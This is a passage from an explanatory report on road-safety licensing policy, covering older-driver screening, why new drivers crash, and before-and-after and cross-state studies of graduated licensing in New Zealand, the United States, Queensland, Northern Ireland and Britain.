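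New Zealand's figures give some reason to doubt the value of the vision test. The ministry's interim statement describes 7,400 drivers who failed an eyesight test between 2005 and 2011 and then had to wear glasses or contact lenses. Their crash rates were virtually the same in the three years before and the three years after, so there is no sign that correcting their eyesight prevented crashes, though the comparison has no control group. About 60 percent of those who failed at their first application were later assessed as not needing lenses to drive.

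Cognitive tests may also endanger older people who stop driving. Denmark added a cognitive screening test to license renewal for drivers aged 70 and over in 2006. *Cognitive screening of older drivers does not produce safety benefits* (Siren and Meng, 2012) compared fatal accidents before and after the change and found no significant difference in the number involving older drivers. Deaths rose among older pedestrians and cyclists but not among younger ones. Siren and Meng concluded that the screening had led some older people to switch from driving to more dangerous ways of getting around. A before-and-after comparison of deaths in a small country can't establish this firmly, but it fits what later happened in Japan.

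In March 2017, Japan began requiring drivers aged 75 and over whose screening test suggested dementia to see a doctor before renewing their licenses. Inada and colleagues (2023) used earlier trends and data on slightly younger drivers to estimate what would have happened without the change. By the end of 2019, older drivers had had about 3,700 fewer collisions than expected, but older pedestrians and cyclists had suffered about 960 more injuries. The injury estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval that reaches almost to zero.

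The Japanese policy may still have been worthwhile. Collisions also injure passengers and other road users, and the estimated fall in collisions was nearly four times the rise in injuries. But a study of drivers' crashes alone would have missed the rise in injuries, and neither figure includes what people lose when they can no longer get to a shop or a friend's house.

New Zealand has since moved away from routine cognitive screening. Under guidance published in September 2026, doctors should not screen drivers on the basis of age alone but should still use the tests when there is a clinical reason, according to a government statement in LiveNews.co.nz's *New GP guidance supports fairer assessments for older drivers* (2026). The change follows a University of Auckland review, which found that common screening tools do not reliably predict driving ability. A poor result for a healthy 80-year-old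 is quite likely to be a false alarm, and a person who loses a license because of it may have to cross busy roads on foot.

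## Why new drivers crash, and how graduated licensing responds

New drivers are most likely to crash in their first months of driving alone, especially late at night or with friends in the car. Tests and driving records are poor predictors of which ones will crash. Graduated licensing restricts every beginner at those riskier times, so the government does not have to work out who is dangerous.

### The first months alone

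For *Crash Risk and Risky Driving Behavior Among Adolescents During Learner and Independent Driving Periods* (2018), Gershon, Ehsani and colleagues put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 Virginia teenagers and recorded their driving as learners and through their first year of driving alone. Crashes and near-crashes were eight times as likely in the first three months of driving alone as in the last three months of supervised driving. Hard braking, rapid acceleration and sharp turns also became about four times as common. As learners, the teenagers had driven about as safely as adults.

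The obvious change at the time of the jump was that the adult had left the passenger seat. The study followed the same people throughout, so a difference between cautious and reckless teenagers can't explain the jump. Youth and lack of practice can't explain it by themselves, since the teenagers were slightly older and more practiced in the more dangerous period. The adult may have pointed out hazards, discouraged showing off or kept the learner on familiar roads, but the study doesn't show which of these mattered most. Near-crashes greatly outnumber crashes in camera studies, so injuries did not necessarily rise eightfold.

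New drivers' crash risk usually falls quickly over their first months of driving. In *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months of driving*, Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) found that about 120 of every 10,000 new drivers in Nova Scotia had a collision in their first month, compared with about 70 in their seventh.

Crash risk varies widely among new drivers. *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of research on the learner stage, describes a camera study of 42 new teenage drivers by Guo and colleagues. About a third had few or no crashes and near-crashes in 18 months. Another third had many and did not improve. The rest began badly but became nearly as safe as the best group after about six months. With about 14 people in each group, the proportions are very rough, but they suggest that average risk falls largely because the last group improves. Restrictions on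 all beginners therefore burden many who would have been safe anyway.

Most beginners' crashes seem to involve mistakes rather than deliberate risk-taking. *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2024) cites research that attributes 75 percent of young novices' crashes to driver error, particularly in detecting and responding to hazards. Mistakes and risk-taking overlap, however, because a driver going too fast has less time to notice a hazard.

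### Separating age from inexperience

It matters for licensing policy whether new drivers crash because they are young or because they are inexperienced. If inexperience is the cause, a 30-year-old beginner needs restrictions too, and a higher minimum age would mainly delay crashes until drivers are older. If immaturity is the cause, a higher minimum age would prevent crashes even if people did not practice while they waited.

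Separating the two requires comparing people who started driving at different ages. *Young driver crash rates by licensing age, driving experience, and license phase* (Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) used New Jersey's licensing and crash records for 410,230 people who began driving alone between the ages of 17 and 20. New Jersey suits this comparison because its minimum age for driving alone is 17 and new drivers under 21 all go through an intermediate stage. Its records cover crashes reported to the police that caused an injury or more than $500 of damage, according to *Driver's Licensure and Driving Outcomes Among Youths With Mood Disorders*, which uses the same state databases.

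Curry and colleagues found that new drivers crashed much more often than drivers of the same age who had been licensed longer. Crash rates also fell in the months after licensing.

| Invented crashes per 1,000 drivers in one month | Licensed this month | Licensed a year ago |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers aged 18 | 12 | 7 |
| Drivers aged 19 | 11 | 6 |

Among drivers of the same age, shown in each row, those with an extra year of experience have five fewer crashes. Among drivers with the same experience, shown in each column, those who are a year older have one fewer. People who start driving at 18 go from 12 crashes to 6 over their first year, so experience would seem to account for five-sixths of their improvement.

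The weakness is that three quantities are tied together:

age now = age at licensing + time since licensing

Two 18-year-olds with different amounts of driving experience must have started at different ages. If people who start at 17 have richer parents than later starters, or like driving more, the comparison mixes those differences with the effect of experience. A larger sample does not solve this problem. Adjusting for age, experience and starting age together does not solve it either, because any two of them determine the third. Researchers therefore have to make an assumption, such as that early and late starters are otherwise alike.

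The speed of the early decline is better evidence for inexperience as a cause. Among Nova Scotia's new drivers, collisions fell by about 40 percent between the first and seventh months, and six months of growing up is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Changes in where and how much people drove could explain part of it, but if new drivers gradually drive more, crashes per mile fell even faster than crashes per driver.

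Licensing rules can disguise the effect of age on crashes. In a 2022 study of Ohio drivers, Walshe and colleagues found that people licensed at 18 crashed more in their first year than those licensed at 16 or 17. Being older is very unlikely to have made them worse drivers. Those under 18 had to take driver education and then drive under restrictions, while those who waited until 18 were exempt from both. The late starters may also have had less access to a car for practice.

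*Learning to Drive Safely* concludes that inexperience is the most important factor in new drivers' crashes and that young age also matters. That is a fair reading, though nobody has a precise figure for how much each contributes.

The Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026) reports that in Britain in 2024, 127 car drivers aged 17 to 24 were killed or seriously injured for every billion miles that the age group drove, compared with 60 at ages 25 to 29 and 24 at ages 56 to 60. The department has no figures for new drivers as such, because it does not link collisions to licensing records for its statistics, so these data cannot show how a 40-year-old beginner compares with a 17-year-old one.

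### Young passengers and night driving

*Teen Driver Risk in Relation to Age and Number of Passengers* (Tefft, Williams and Grabowski, 2012) gives the best-known American estimate of how passengers affect young drivers' risk. Compared with driving alone, a 16- or 17-year-old driver's risk of dying per mile was 44 percent higher with one passenger under 21 and nobody older in the car. It was twice as high with two young passengers and four times as high with three or more. With a passenger aged 35 or over, it was 62 percent lower.

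The figures count only drivers' deaths, so they do not rise simply because a fuller car has more people who could be killed. But they still reflect more than the effect of passengers. A car carrying four teenagers is more likely than most to be coming home from a party, and its driver may be a different sort of person from one who mostly drives alone to work.

Camera studies have produced less consistent results. *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents*, a review, describes a study in which teenagers had almost four times the adult rate of crashes and near-crashes during their first 18 months. Their risk was higher when they drove alone than when they had passengers. Adult passengers could explain this result if they have a calming effect. Most events in such studies are also minor, and friends might make rare severe crashes more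 likely without increasing the number of minor ones.

One objection to passenger limits is that friends who cannot share a car will take two. The table below uses the American ratios for a rough check of this objection. This requires assuming that the passengers cause the extra risk, that both drivers are equally inexperienced, and that everyone in a car is as likely to die as the driver. A teenager driving alone over the same distance counts as 1.

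| Group of teenagers | Driver deaths, one car | Driver deaths, two cars | All deaths, one car | All deaths, two cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.0 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Four (two in each car if they split up) | 4.0 | 2.9 | 16.0 | 5.8 |

Splitting up a group of three slightly increases expected driver deaths but reduces total deaths, because fewer people are in each crash. Splitting up a group of four reduces both. This weakens the objection, though the result would change if the ratios mostly reflected the kind of trip.

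Driving at night is also much more dangerous than driving by day. *Graduated Driver Licensing Night Driving Restrictions* (Shults and Williams, 2016) covers American drivers aged 16 and 17 who were involved in fatal crashes from 2009 to 2014. Of these drivers, 31 percent crashed between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., although only about 11 percent of the age group's trips took place in those hours. A fatal crash was therefore about 3.6 times as likely on a trip during those hours as on a trip at other times. Possible reasons include darkness, tiredness, alcohol and faster driving on empty roads.

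Fifty-seven percent of the night crashes happened before midnight, because more teenagers are out then. A restriction that starts at midnight covers some very dangerous hours but misses most of the fatal crashes.

### From beginner's permits to three stages

Parts of graduated licensing, such as the supervised beginner's permit and the daytime-only junior license, go back to the American model act of 1926 and its promoters. In the early 1970s, Patricia Waller, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina's Highway Safety Research Center, and others combined such elements into a system for learning to drive. Beginners would first gain experience where the risk was low and face harder conditions only as they improved.

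NHTSA published a model graduated licensing system in 1977. Maryland adopted parts of the idea in 1979 and California did so in 1983, but New Zealand had the first complete system, in 1987. In 1996, Florida became the first American state to adopt all three stages.

The learner stage takes advantage of the low risk that Gershon and colleagues measured under supervision. Governments differ on how long the stage should last. The Department for Transport cites Victoria, Australia, which requires at least 12 months for learners under 21, six months for those aged 21 to 24 and three months for older learners. New York and California require six months, but only for people under 18. Ontario requires 12 months, or eight for learners who take a course.

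The intermediate stage begins when crash risk jumps, and its restrictions limit new drivers to safer trips during their most dangerous months. The special restrictions end in the full stage, sometimes only for drivers who have avoided offenses.

The table matches the usual rules to the risks they target, and adds what Northern Ireland chose in 2026.

| Rule | Risk it targets | Northern Ireland's version |
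|---|---|---|
| Minimum learner period | Too little practice before driving alone | Six months for car drivers of any age |
| Logbook or required hours | Practice only on easy roads or in good weather | Training modules that an instructor or supervising driver signs off |
| Night limit | Darkness, tiredness and late social trips | None on driving alone |
| Passenger limit | Distraction and pressure from friends | For six months, drivers under 24 may carry one passenger aged 14 to 20 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. |
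| Novice plates | Other drivers expecting too much; police not recognizing novices | R plates for two years |
| Penalties for early offenses | Bad habits forming | Loss of the license at six penalty points within two years |

### Northern Ireland's scheme

Northern Ireland's graduated licensing scheme, which began on October 1, 2026, treats inexperience and youth as separate problems. The learning period, logbook and plates apply to new car drivers of every age, while the passenger limit applies only to those under 24. The law behind the scheme dates from 2016, but the Assembly did not approve the regulations to start it until June 23, 2026, according to the Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026).

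The six months run from the date the learner's provisional license becomes valid, not from the first lesson, so a learner could spend most of that time not driving. The logbook is supposed to prevent this. Learners complete it in an app that costs £17, and they cannot book the road test until every module has a signature. The published requirements set no minimum number of hours at the wheel, and a supervising parent can sign, so the amount of practice will depend heavily on the family.

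Northern Ireland's passenger limit is mild by international standards. TRL's *The potential impact of Graduated Driver Licensing in Northern Ireland* describes a recommended system that bars new drivers from driving alone from 9 or 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and limits young passengers. The proposals TRL assessed would have banned all passengers aged 14 to 20 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. and lowered the alcohol limit for new drivers. The final rule allows one such passenger, and the department did not list a lower alcohol limit among the measures at the launch.

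A new driver can still take three friends home at 10:30 p.m., or drive alone at 3 a.m. If the American ratios apply, the rule restricts the most dangerous combination, a full car late at night, but does not address most of the other extra risk. The rule exempts immediate family. It also does not apply if someone aged 21 or over who has held a full license for three years sits in the front, which fits the evidence that older passengers make young drivers safer.

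The scheme also removes the 45-mile-per-hour limit on learners and new drivers in Northern Ireland, who may now drive up to the posted limit. This lets learners practice at the speeds they will later drive at, which matters because 71 percent of the people killed or seriously injured in collisions involving drivers aged 17 to 23 in 2024 were on rural roads, according to the Department for Infrastructure's *Graduated Driver Licensing*. But new drivers may also crash at higher speeds. If the number of serious crashes hardly changes, the other rules could still be preventing some crashes while the higher speeds make others more serious.

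Breaking the passenger rule or failing to display the plate can bring three penalty points and a fine of up to £1,000. An existing law revokes the license at six points, so two such offenses are enough to lose it. The plate has a blue R on white for the first six months and a white R on blue after that. An officer who sees a full car with a blue R at midnight has a reason to look more closely, although the passengers may be allowed, for example because the driver is 30 or they are the driver's sisters.

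The department expects young people and their parents to be "the main enforcers." The review of driving technology describes an experiment that gives some support for involving parents. An in-car monitor worked better when families also saw the teenager's driving scores than when it gave feedback only to the teenager. This is quite different from relying on parents who have no monitor and are asleep when the offense happens.

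Hardly anyone is driving under the new passenger limit yet. According to nidirect, a learner whose provisional license began on October 1 cannot take the road test before April 1, 2027, unless they qualify for an exemption as a carer. People who were already learning can take the old test until March 31 and, if they pass, drive under the old rules, with amber plates and a 45-mile-per-hour limit for a year. Crash figures from the winter of 2026 therefore cannot show whether the new restrictions on qualified drivers work, and the useful comparison will start in April.

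### Great Britain's undecided learning period

Great Britain has no minimum learning period. A learner can take the road test as soon as they have passed the theory test and found an appointment. From January to May 11, 2026, the government consulted on a minimum of three or six months, according to the bulletin *Reminder* (2026). The Department for Transport stated no preferred option, and also asked about compulsory hours, a syllabus and whether the rules should depend on age. The government had apparently not announced a decision by early December.

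The British period would run from the theory test to the road test, not from the start of the provisional license as in Northern Ireland. Learners would at least have studied the rules before it began, but those who had practiced for months before taking the theory test would have to wait as long as complete beginners.

Many British learners already practice a lot. In studies the department cites, new drivers reported an average of 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and 13 to 20 hours with family or friends. A minimum learning period would mostly affect people who now learn unusually fast or with little practice. Whether it made them safer would depend on how much they drove during the extra months, and a waiting period alone does not require them to drive at all.

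The department argues for compulsory measures partly because voluntary ones failed in a trial. Its Driver2020 project offered five measures to groups of young learners and new drivers, and found no effect on the collisions they reported in their first year. Very few people took up the offers, and the department concludes that this "points to a need for mandatory measures." Low uptake is a good reason to doubt voluntary schemes, but it does not show that the same measures would have worked if everyone had taken part. The case for a learning period therefore depends on the foreign evidence the department also cites, much of which comes from places that changed several rules at once.

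Britain already revokes the license of any new driver who collects six penalty points within two years, and the driver must pass both tests again to regain it. It has no night or passenger limits, and the consultation on learning did not propose any. Even so, deaths of car drivers aged 17 to 24 fell from 448 in 1990 to 73 in 2024. A similar fall in a country that introduced graduated licensing during those years would not by itself show that the policy caused it.

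The Road Safety Trust funds a separate Young Drivers' Commission of 30 people aged 17 to 24, some of whom do not drive. The commission can advise the government but cannot change the rules. It expects to present recommendations on training, testing and licensing in summer 2027, according to PACTS's *Young Drivers’ Commission to give young people a leading voice* (2026).

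## Before-and-after studies of graduated licensing in single places

To judge a new licensing law in a single state or country, researchers need a control group that the law did not affect but that faced the same roads, weather and fuel prices. Most have used older drivers in the same place and divided the young drivers' rate ratio by the older drivers'. If the rate falls by 28 percent among young drivers and 4 percent among older drivers, the result is 0.72 ÷ 0.96 = 0.75, so the researchers credit the law with a 25 percent reduction.

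This method assumes that without the law both groups' crashes would have changed by the same proportion, which is not always plausible. Between 1976 and 1996, deaths per licensed driver rose among American 16-year-olds but fell among drivers over 17, according to Foss (2009), *Using Research to Drive Public Policy*. If that trend had continued, the method would have made the laws of the late 1990s look less effective than they were. A recession could make a law look more effective than it was, if young people are the first to lose their jobs and drive less.

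An interrupted time series is a stronger design because it uses many months of data on each side of the law. One common form is:

log(crash rate) = a + b × month + c × (1 after the law, 0 before) + d × months since the law

Here b is the trend that already existed, c is any sudden jump when the law starts, and d is any change in the trend afterward. Including b keeps a decline that was already under way from being counted as an effect of the law. But the effects of anything else that happened in the same month would also appear in c or d, so the study still needs a control group.

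### New Zealand, Michigan and North Carolina

New Zealand's 1987 system kept new drivers aged 15 to 24 out of risky situations, such as driving after dark, while they gained experience. In an evaluation published in 1996, John Langley, Alex Wagenaar and Dorothy Begg studied serious injury crashes from 1979 to 1992. Injuries among young people fell by 23 percent soon after the system began. But they also fell in the comparison groups, and Langley said in NZSM's *Cutting the Road Toll or Road Users?* (1994) that the true effect could be as low as 7 percent. That would mean injuries in one comparison group fell by about 17 percent without new licensing rules.

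The early American results were larger and less sensitive to the control. Michigan's law, which took effect in April 1997, required extended supervised practice, certified by an adult, and two rounds of driver education. It also banned new drivers from driving alone between midnight and 5 a.m. Jean Shope and colleagues found that crashes per 1,000 16-year-olds fell from 154 in 1996 to 111 in 1999, according to the University of Michigan's *Michigan's graduated licensing program for teen drivers has significantly reduced crashes*. After adjusting for the general trend, the drop was 25 percent. Fatal crashes fell from 54 to 37, but with numbers this small, the drop could be due to chance. *Spatial variation in teens' crash rate reduction* (Goldstick, Carter and colleagues, 2019) found that teenagers' injury crashes in the state fell by 34 percent overall, and by more in areas with more alcohol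 outlets.

North Carolina's law, which took effect in December 1997, was stricter. Until then, a 16-year-old could drive alone after a few hours of practice in a driver education course. Under the new law, teenagers had to drive with a supervisor for 12 months, the last six without a traffic conviction. For at least six months after that, they could drive alone only between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. Foss and two colleagues compared 1996 with the year from December 1998. Crashes per 16-year-old fell by about 23 percent, while the rate for drivers aged 25 to 54 rose by almost 6 percent, so the 16-year-olds' rate fell by 27 percent relative to the older group's.

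Hospital records, which do not depend on police reports, show 36.5 percent fewer admissions of 16-year-old drivers. A later study put the long-term reduction in crashes at 38 percent for 16-year-olds and 20 percent for 17-year-olds. The UNC Highway Safety Research Center's *Examining the Driver Licensing System* reports a 46 percent reduction in serious and fatal injuries at age 16.

Both research teams had a stake in graduated licensing. Foss's center at the University of North Carolina had advised the task force that recommended the law, and Patricia Waller, who helped devise graduated licensing in the 1970s, co-wrote the Michigan study. However, the two teams got similar results from separate state records, and *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (2011), a Cochrane review, found fewer crashes in every jurisdiction it covered.

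### New Jersey and the choice of control

New Jersey had long barred people under 17 from driving alone. In 2001 it added a learner stage of at least six months and an intermediate stage of at least a year, with no driving between midnight and 5 a.m. and only one passenger from outside the household. These rules apply to new drivers up to age 20, while those 21 and over have a three-month learner stage and no night or passenger limits. Most states' rules end at 18, but Indiana extended its night and passenger limits to new drivers under 21 in 2015, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Effect of Extending Graduated Driver Licensing to Older Novice Drivers*.

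Williams, Chaudhary and Tison (2010), in *Evaluation of New Jersey's Graduated Driver Licensing Program*, used drivers aged 25 to 59 as the control. They could not use neighboring states because those states changed their laws in the same years. They counted crashes in state police records for 1998–2000 and 2002–2005, and in the federal database of fatal crashes for 1995–2000 and 2002–2007.

| New Jersey drivers in crashes | Before | After | After ÷ before |
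|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes per 1,000 people aged 17 | 138.7 | 138.6 | 1.00 |
| All crashes per 1,000 people aged 25–59 | 48.6 | 58.0 | 1.19 |
| Fatal crashes per 100,000 people aged 17 | 28.4 | 19.4 | 0.68 |
| Fatal crashes per 100,000 people aged 25–59 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 0.90 |

The study reports a 16 percent reduction in all crashes at age 17, but the crash rate among 17-year-olds did not change. It fell only relative to the rate among older drivers, which rose. Some of that rise is probably an artifact of the state's early records, which were missing crashes and many drivers' dates of birth. The estimate is still valid if the gaps affected all ages equally, but the police records alone aren't enough to determine whether they did.

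The federal data are more convincing because they do not have this problem. The 17-year-olds' fatal crash rate itself fell by about a third, and it fell by 25 percent relative to the older group. A standard calculation from the counts gives a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 40 percent for the relative drop.

Results for other ages also help test the method. Total crashes fell by 10 percent among 18-year-olds, many of whom were still under the restrictions, and by only 2 percent among people aged 19 to 24, most of whom were not, as we would expect if the law worked. But fatal crashes among people aged 20 to 24 rose by a statistically significant 14 percent relative to the older group, for no known reason. An adjusted change of that size can evidently occur without a change in licensing, so the 4 percent fall in fatal crashes among 18-year-olds is very weak evidence that the law had an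 effect.

### Which rules reduced crashes?

All three American laws changed several rules at once. The effect of the night limit is the easiest to isolate. The last column below shows how much further crashes fell in the restricted hours than in the daytime.

| Place and age | Restricted hours | Fall in those hours | Fall in other hours | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 16 | Midnight–5 a.m. | 53% | 24% (5 a.m.–9 p.m.) | 38% |
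| North Carolina, 16 | 9 p.m.–5 a.m. | 43% | 20% | 29% |
| New Jersey, 17 | Midnight–5 a.m. | 40% | 15% | 30% |

In Michigan, crashes between 9 p.m. and midnight, when teenagers could still drive alone, fell by only 21 percent, slightly less than in the daytime. The restricted hours themselves therefore seem to matter, and Shope suggested starting the limit before midnight.

Night limits that start at midnight account for little of the total reduction in crashes. Only about 4 percent of the New Jersey 17-year-olds' crashes had happened in the restricted hours. If those crashes had fallen by only 15 percent, as crashes at other times did, the overall reduction would have been about 15 percent instead of 16. The limit matters more for deaths, since 14 percent of the fatal crashes happened in those hours.

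There is no clear evidence that passenger limits contributed to these reductions. North Carolina did not have one until December 2002, so it cannot explain the early reduction there. In New Jersey, 17-year-olds' fatal crashes with two or more passengers fell by 23 percent, and those with fewer passengers fell by 27 percent. If the passenger limit had been effective, crashes with two or more passengers should have fallen more. But there were only 49 of these crashes before the law and 42 after it, and drivers could still carry any number of relatives from their own household. The researchers could not repeat the test with more data because police records omitted uninjured passengers.

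In North Carolina the daytime reduction most likely came from the learner stage, through delay, practice or both. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) followed people from the day they could first drive alone. Among those licensed at 16, the share who crashed within their first six months was 14.1 percent before the law and 12.3 percent after it, a fall of 13 percent. But the share also fell, from 5.8 to 5.3 percent, among new drivers aged 25 to 54, who were exempt from the new stages. Dividing the 16-year-olds' after-to-before ratio by the older drivers' leaves a reduction of about 5 percent for the year of practice and the 9 p.m. limit together.

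Most of the 27 percent reduction per 16-year-old therefore probably came from fewer of them driving alone. The comparison is rough, because the 2014 study covers people licensed up to 2004 and adult beginners are an imperfect control for teenagers. In California, crashes rose among adult beginners, so the study's unadjusted figures would tend to understate any benefit there. Foss and colleagues tried to correct for such trends but got results that made little sense. The New Zealand researchers also concluded that their country's system had mainly reduced the number of young people driving.

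North Carolina cut its learner stage from 12 months to six during the pandemic, then set it at nine months from 2024, according to WSOC-TV. Natalie O'Brien of the UNC center told the public radio station WFDD (2023) that preliminary data showed 12 percent more crashes among 16-year-olds after the cut. We would expect this increase if a longer learner stage prevents crashes at 16, but the state had also let teenagers start driving alone before taking the road test, and traffic was changing for other reasons. Researchers at the center told NC Health News that nobody had studied the move from 12 months to nine.

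### Rushing to get a license before the law

If many teenagers hurry to get a license before a law takes effect, crashes rise just before that date and fall just after, which could look like a benefit of the law. The North Carolina comparison avoids most of this problem because it starts from 1996, and the legislature did not pass the law until April 1997.

A rush could also have left some 16-year-olds under the old rules in the "after" year. On average, about half of the people aged 16 in that year had already turned 15, the minimum age for a permit, when the law took effect. Those who already had a permit could get an unrestricted license as before. This would make the law's effect look smaller than it was, and may be one reason the long-term estimate of 38 percent is higher than the first.

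Williams and colleagues left 2001 out of the New Jersey study. Anyone who was 17 in 2002 or later had turned 17 after the law began, so could not have gotten a license under the old system. Shope's team used data from 1999, almost two years after Michigan's law took effect, and the New Zealand data run for about five years after the change. A short rush to get licenses before the rules changed is unlikely to explain the Michigan or New Zealand result.

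### Queensland's 100 hours

Queensland, Australia, already had a graduated system when it tightened the rules for new drivers under 25 in July 2007. It doubled the minimum learner stage to 12 months and required 100 logged hours of supervised driving, ten of them at night. Up to ten hours with an instructor counted triple, so a learner could meet the requirement in 80 hours. In the first year of driving alone, people could carry only one passenger under 21, apart from family, between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. The state also restricted phones and high-powered cars. It lowered the minimum age for learners by six months, so people could still drive alone at 17.

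Queensland is useful for separating the effect of better driving from the effect of delayed solo driving. Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, found no significant change in the age at which people there began driving alone. They also measured crashes per license holder, so a fall in the number of drivers would not by itself have lowered the rate.

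The study used an interrupted time series with monthly data from 1999 to 2012. For serious crashes, in which someone died or went to the hospital, the data ran to 2013. After the reform, novices' injury crashes per license fell by 13.1 percent a year. That figure includes learners, who rarely crash under supervision. The longer learner stage probably increased their share of license holders, which would lower the crash rate even if nobody drove better. The table therefore covers only people in the intermediate stage and compares them with fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29.

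| Change per year in crashes per license holder | Before July 2007 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, intermediate stage | +0.2% | −9.3% |
| Injury crashes, fully licensed, 25–29 | +0.5% | −6.7% |
| Serious crashes, intermediate stage | +2.2% | −3.6% |
| Serious crashes, fully licensed, 25–29 | +3.0% | −2.4% |

Most of the improvement also happened among drivers the reform did not target. The global recession began soon after the new rules and may have reduced driving in both groups. The older group is close enough in age to be a reasonable, though imperfect, control for this, since teenagers may have had more trouble finding work. (Foss and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2014 study by ignoring crashes after 2007.) For injury crashes, the trend improved by about two percentage points a year more among the new drivers than among the older group, which suggests a modest benefit.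 For serious crashes, the difference was under half a point, far too small to distinguish from chance.

Novices' share of all serious crashes in the state did not start falling any faster either. This share is a useful measure because the police changed how they recorded injuries in 2006, which could have produced a false drop in serious crashes but should have affected drivers of all ages. The study gives little sign that the reform achieved its stated purpose of reducing deaths and serious injuries.

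Novices' night crashes fell by 15.9 percent a year and their crashes with passengers by 13.5 percent, so Senserrick and colleagues suggest that the night passenger limit was a key contributor. But crashes with passengers fell only slightly faster than all novice crashes, which fell by 13.1 percent a year, and there were too few night crashes with passengers to analyze separately. Alcohol-related crashes fell fastest, by 18.6 percent a year, although the zero-alcohol rule for novices under 25 had not changed. The study cannot separate the effect of the 100 hours from that of the longer learner stage, because both began on the same day.

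## Comparisons across American states and pooled estimates

Studies of a single state usually use older drivers as the control. Studies that compare states can also use teenagers of the same age in states that had not yet changed their rules. American states adopted graduated licensing at different times and in different versions, which gave researchers a large natural experiment. *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities* (Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey, 2005) reports that one state added an intermediate stage in 1996, three in 1997, six in 1998 and eleven in 1999, and that 38 had one by the end of 2002. The travel-diary study by Zhu and colleagues reports that all 50 had some form of graduated licensing by January 2012. Researchers can still compare strict laws with weak ones, but no state is left without graduated licensing.

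### What a comparison of states controls for

The calculation works as it does in a single state, except that researchers divide the change in states that adopt a law by the change over the same years in states that do not. National studies make this comparison for dozens of states at once, often with a model of this form:

log(expected deaths) = state term + year term + c × (1 with the law, 0 without) + other measured factors

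The state term covers whatever stays the same over time within a state, such as its climate and rural roads. The year term covers changes that all states share, such as safer cars. The rate ratio for the law is e^c. Dee and colleagues also adjusted for population, unemployment, speed limits, seat-belt laws and drunk-driving laws.

The method can mislead if something else that mainly affects teenagers changes in a state at about the time its law starts. As a check, Dee and colleagues ran the same model on people aged 24 to 26, who were too old for the new rules. The estimated change was only 1.5 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Teenage deaths also followed no clear trend in the years before states adopted their laws, though the estimates for individual years were imprecise.

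### The main national estimates

Dee and colleagues counted everyone aged 15 to 17 who died in traffic in 48 states, including passengers and pedestrians. Chen, Baker and Li (2006), in *Graduated Driver Licensing Programs and Fatal Crashes of 16-Year-Old Drivers*, counted 16-year-old drivers in fatal crashes in 43 states. They left out the year before each law, when teenagers may have rushed to get a license, and the year after it, when many 16-year-olds still drove under the old rules.

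In *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, McCartt, Teoh and colleagues (2010) compared laws by strength and used the fatal crash rate of drivers aged 30 to 59 to adjust for other factors. In the dissertation *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program*, Masten (2011) criticized all of these studies and tried to improve on them by studying a longer period and including a separate trend for each state.

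| Study | Years | Who is counted | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee and colleagues | 1992–2002 | Deaths at ages 15–17 | −5.6% for any three-stage law; −19% for "good" laws |
| Chen and colleagues | 1994–2004 | Drivers aged 16 in fatal crashes | −11% for any three-stage law; −16% to −21% for the most effective combinations |
| McCartt and colleagues | 1996–2007 | Drivers aged 15–17 in fatal crashes | −11% for "fair" laws and −30% for "good" ones, compared with "poor" |
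| Masten | 1986–2007 | Drivers aged 16 in fatal crashes | −16% to −26%, depending on the number of restrictions |

The ratings come from IIHS. In the version that Dee and colleagues used, a "good" law required at least six months as a learner and, until age 17, either a night-driving limit starting by 10 p.m. or a limit of one teenage passenger.

The average estimates for all three-stage laws are imprecise. A standard calculation from Dee's figures gives a confidence interval from about 0.5 to 10 percent, and Chen's runs from 1 to 20 percent. The 19 percent estimate for good laws is further from zero, but only seven states had such laws by 2002, and most of those laws were recent. Dee and colleagues also found signs that the benefit shrank after three years, perhaps because enforcement or publicity faded, though few states had had a law for that long.

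Another analysis of the national data compared age groups within each state. Between 1990 and 2007, adopting a basic law was associated with an 8 to 14 percent fall in the number of 16- and 17-year-old drivers in fatal crashes relative to drivers aged 21 to 25. The fall relative to 19- and 20-year-olds was not statistically significant, but they are a less suitable comparison group because many had recently been through graduated licensing themselves. Laws rated below "good" showed no reduction relative to either group.

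Dee and colleagues roughly estimated whether the laws' benefits justified the restrictions on teenagers. Ten states in their data had no graduated licensing at the end of 2002, and a 5.6 percent reduction in deaths there would have saved about 23 lives a year. At $7.3 million per life, a typical figure in economic studies, the benefit was $88 for each person aged 15 to 17. They noted that many teenagers might pay that much for a full license. But the calculation leaves out injuries and uses the study's lowest estimate. With the 19 percent reduction for good laws, the benefit would be about $300 per teenager.

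### Why the national estimates differ

Much of the difference between 5.6 and 11 percent could come from which deaths are counted. Dee's data include 15- to 17-year-olds killed as pedestrians or as passengers of 20-year-old drivers, but licensing rules for younger teenagers do little to prevent those deaths. If only half of the deaths at 15 to 17 involved drivers covered by the law, a 5.6 percent fall in all deaths would mean an 11 percent fall in the deaths the law could affect. Chen and colleagues argue that including 17-year-olds also dilutes the result, because the laws affect 16-year-olds more.

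The 30 percent figure is larger partly because it compares the strictest laws with the weakest. It also depends on McCartt and colleagues' disputed choice not to give each state its own term in the model, which means the estimate reflects lasting differences between states as well as changes within them. According to Masten, they argued that state-level adjustments would wrongly remove part of the laws' effect, because particular states had adopted the strictest laws, and had done so late in the period. This is a real difficulty, but without the adjustments, a state with a strict law and roads that are safer for other reasons makes the law look more effective than it is.

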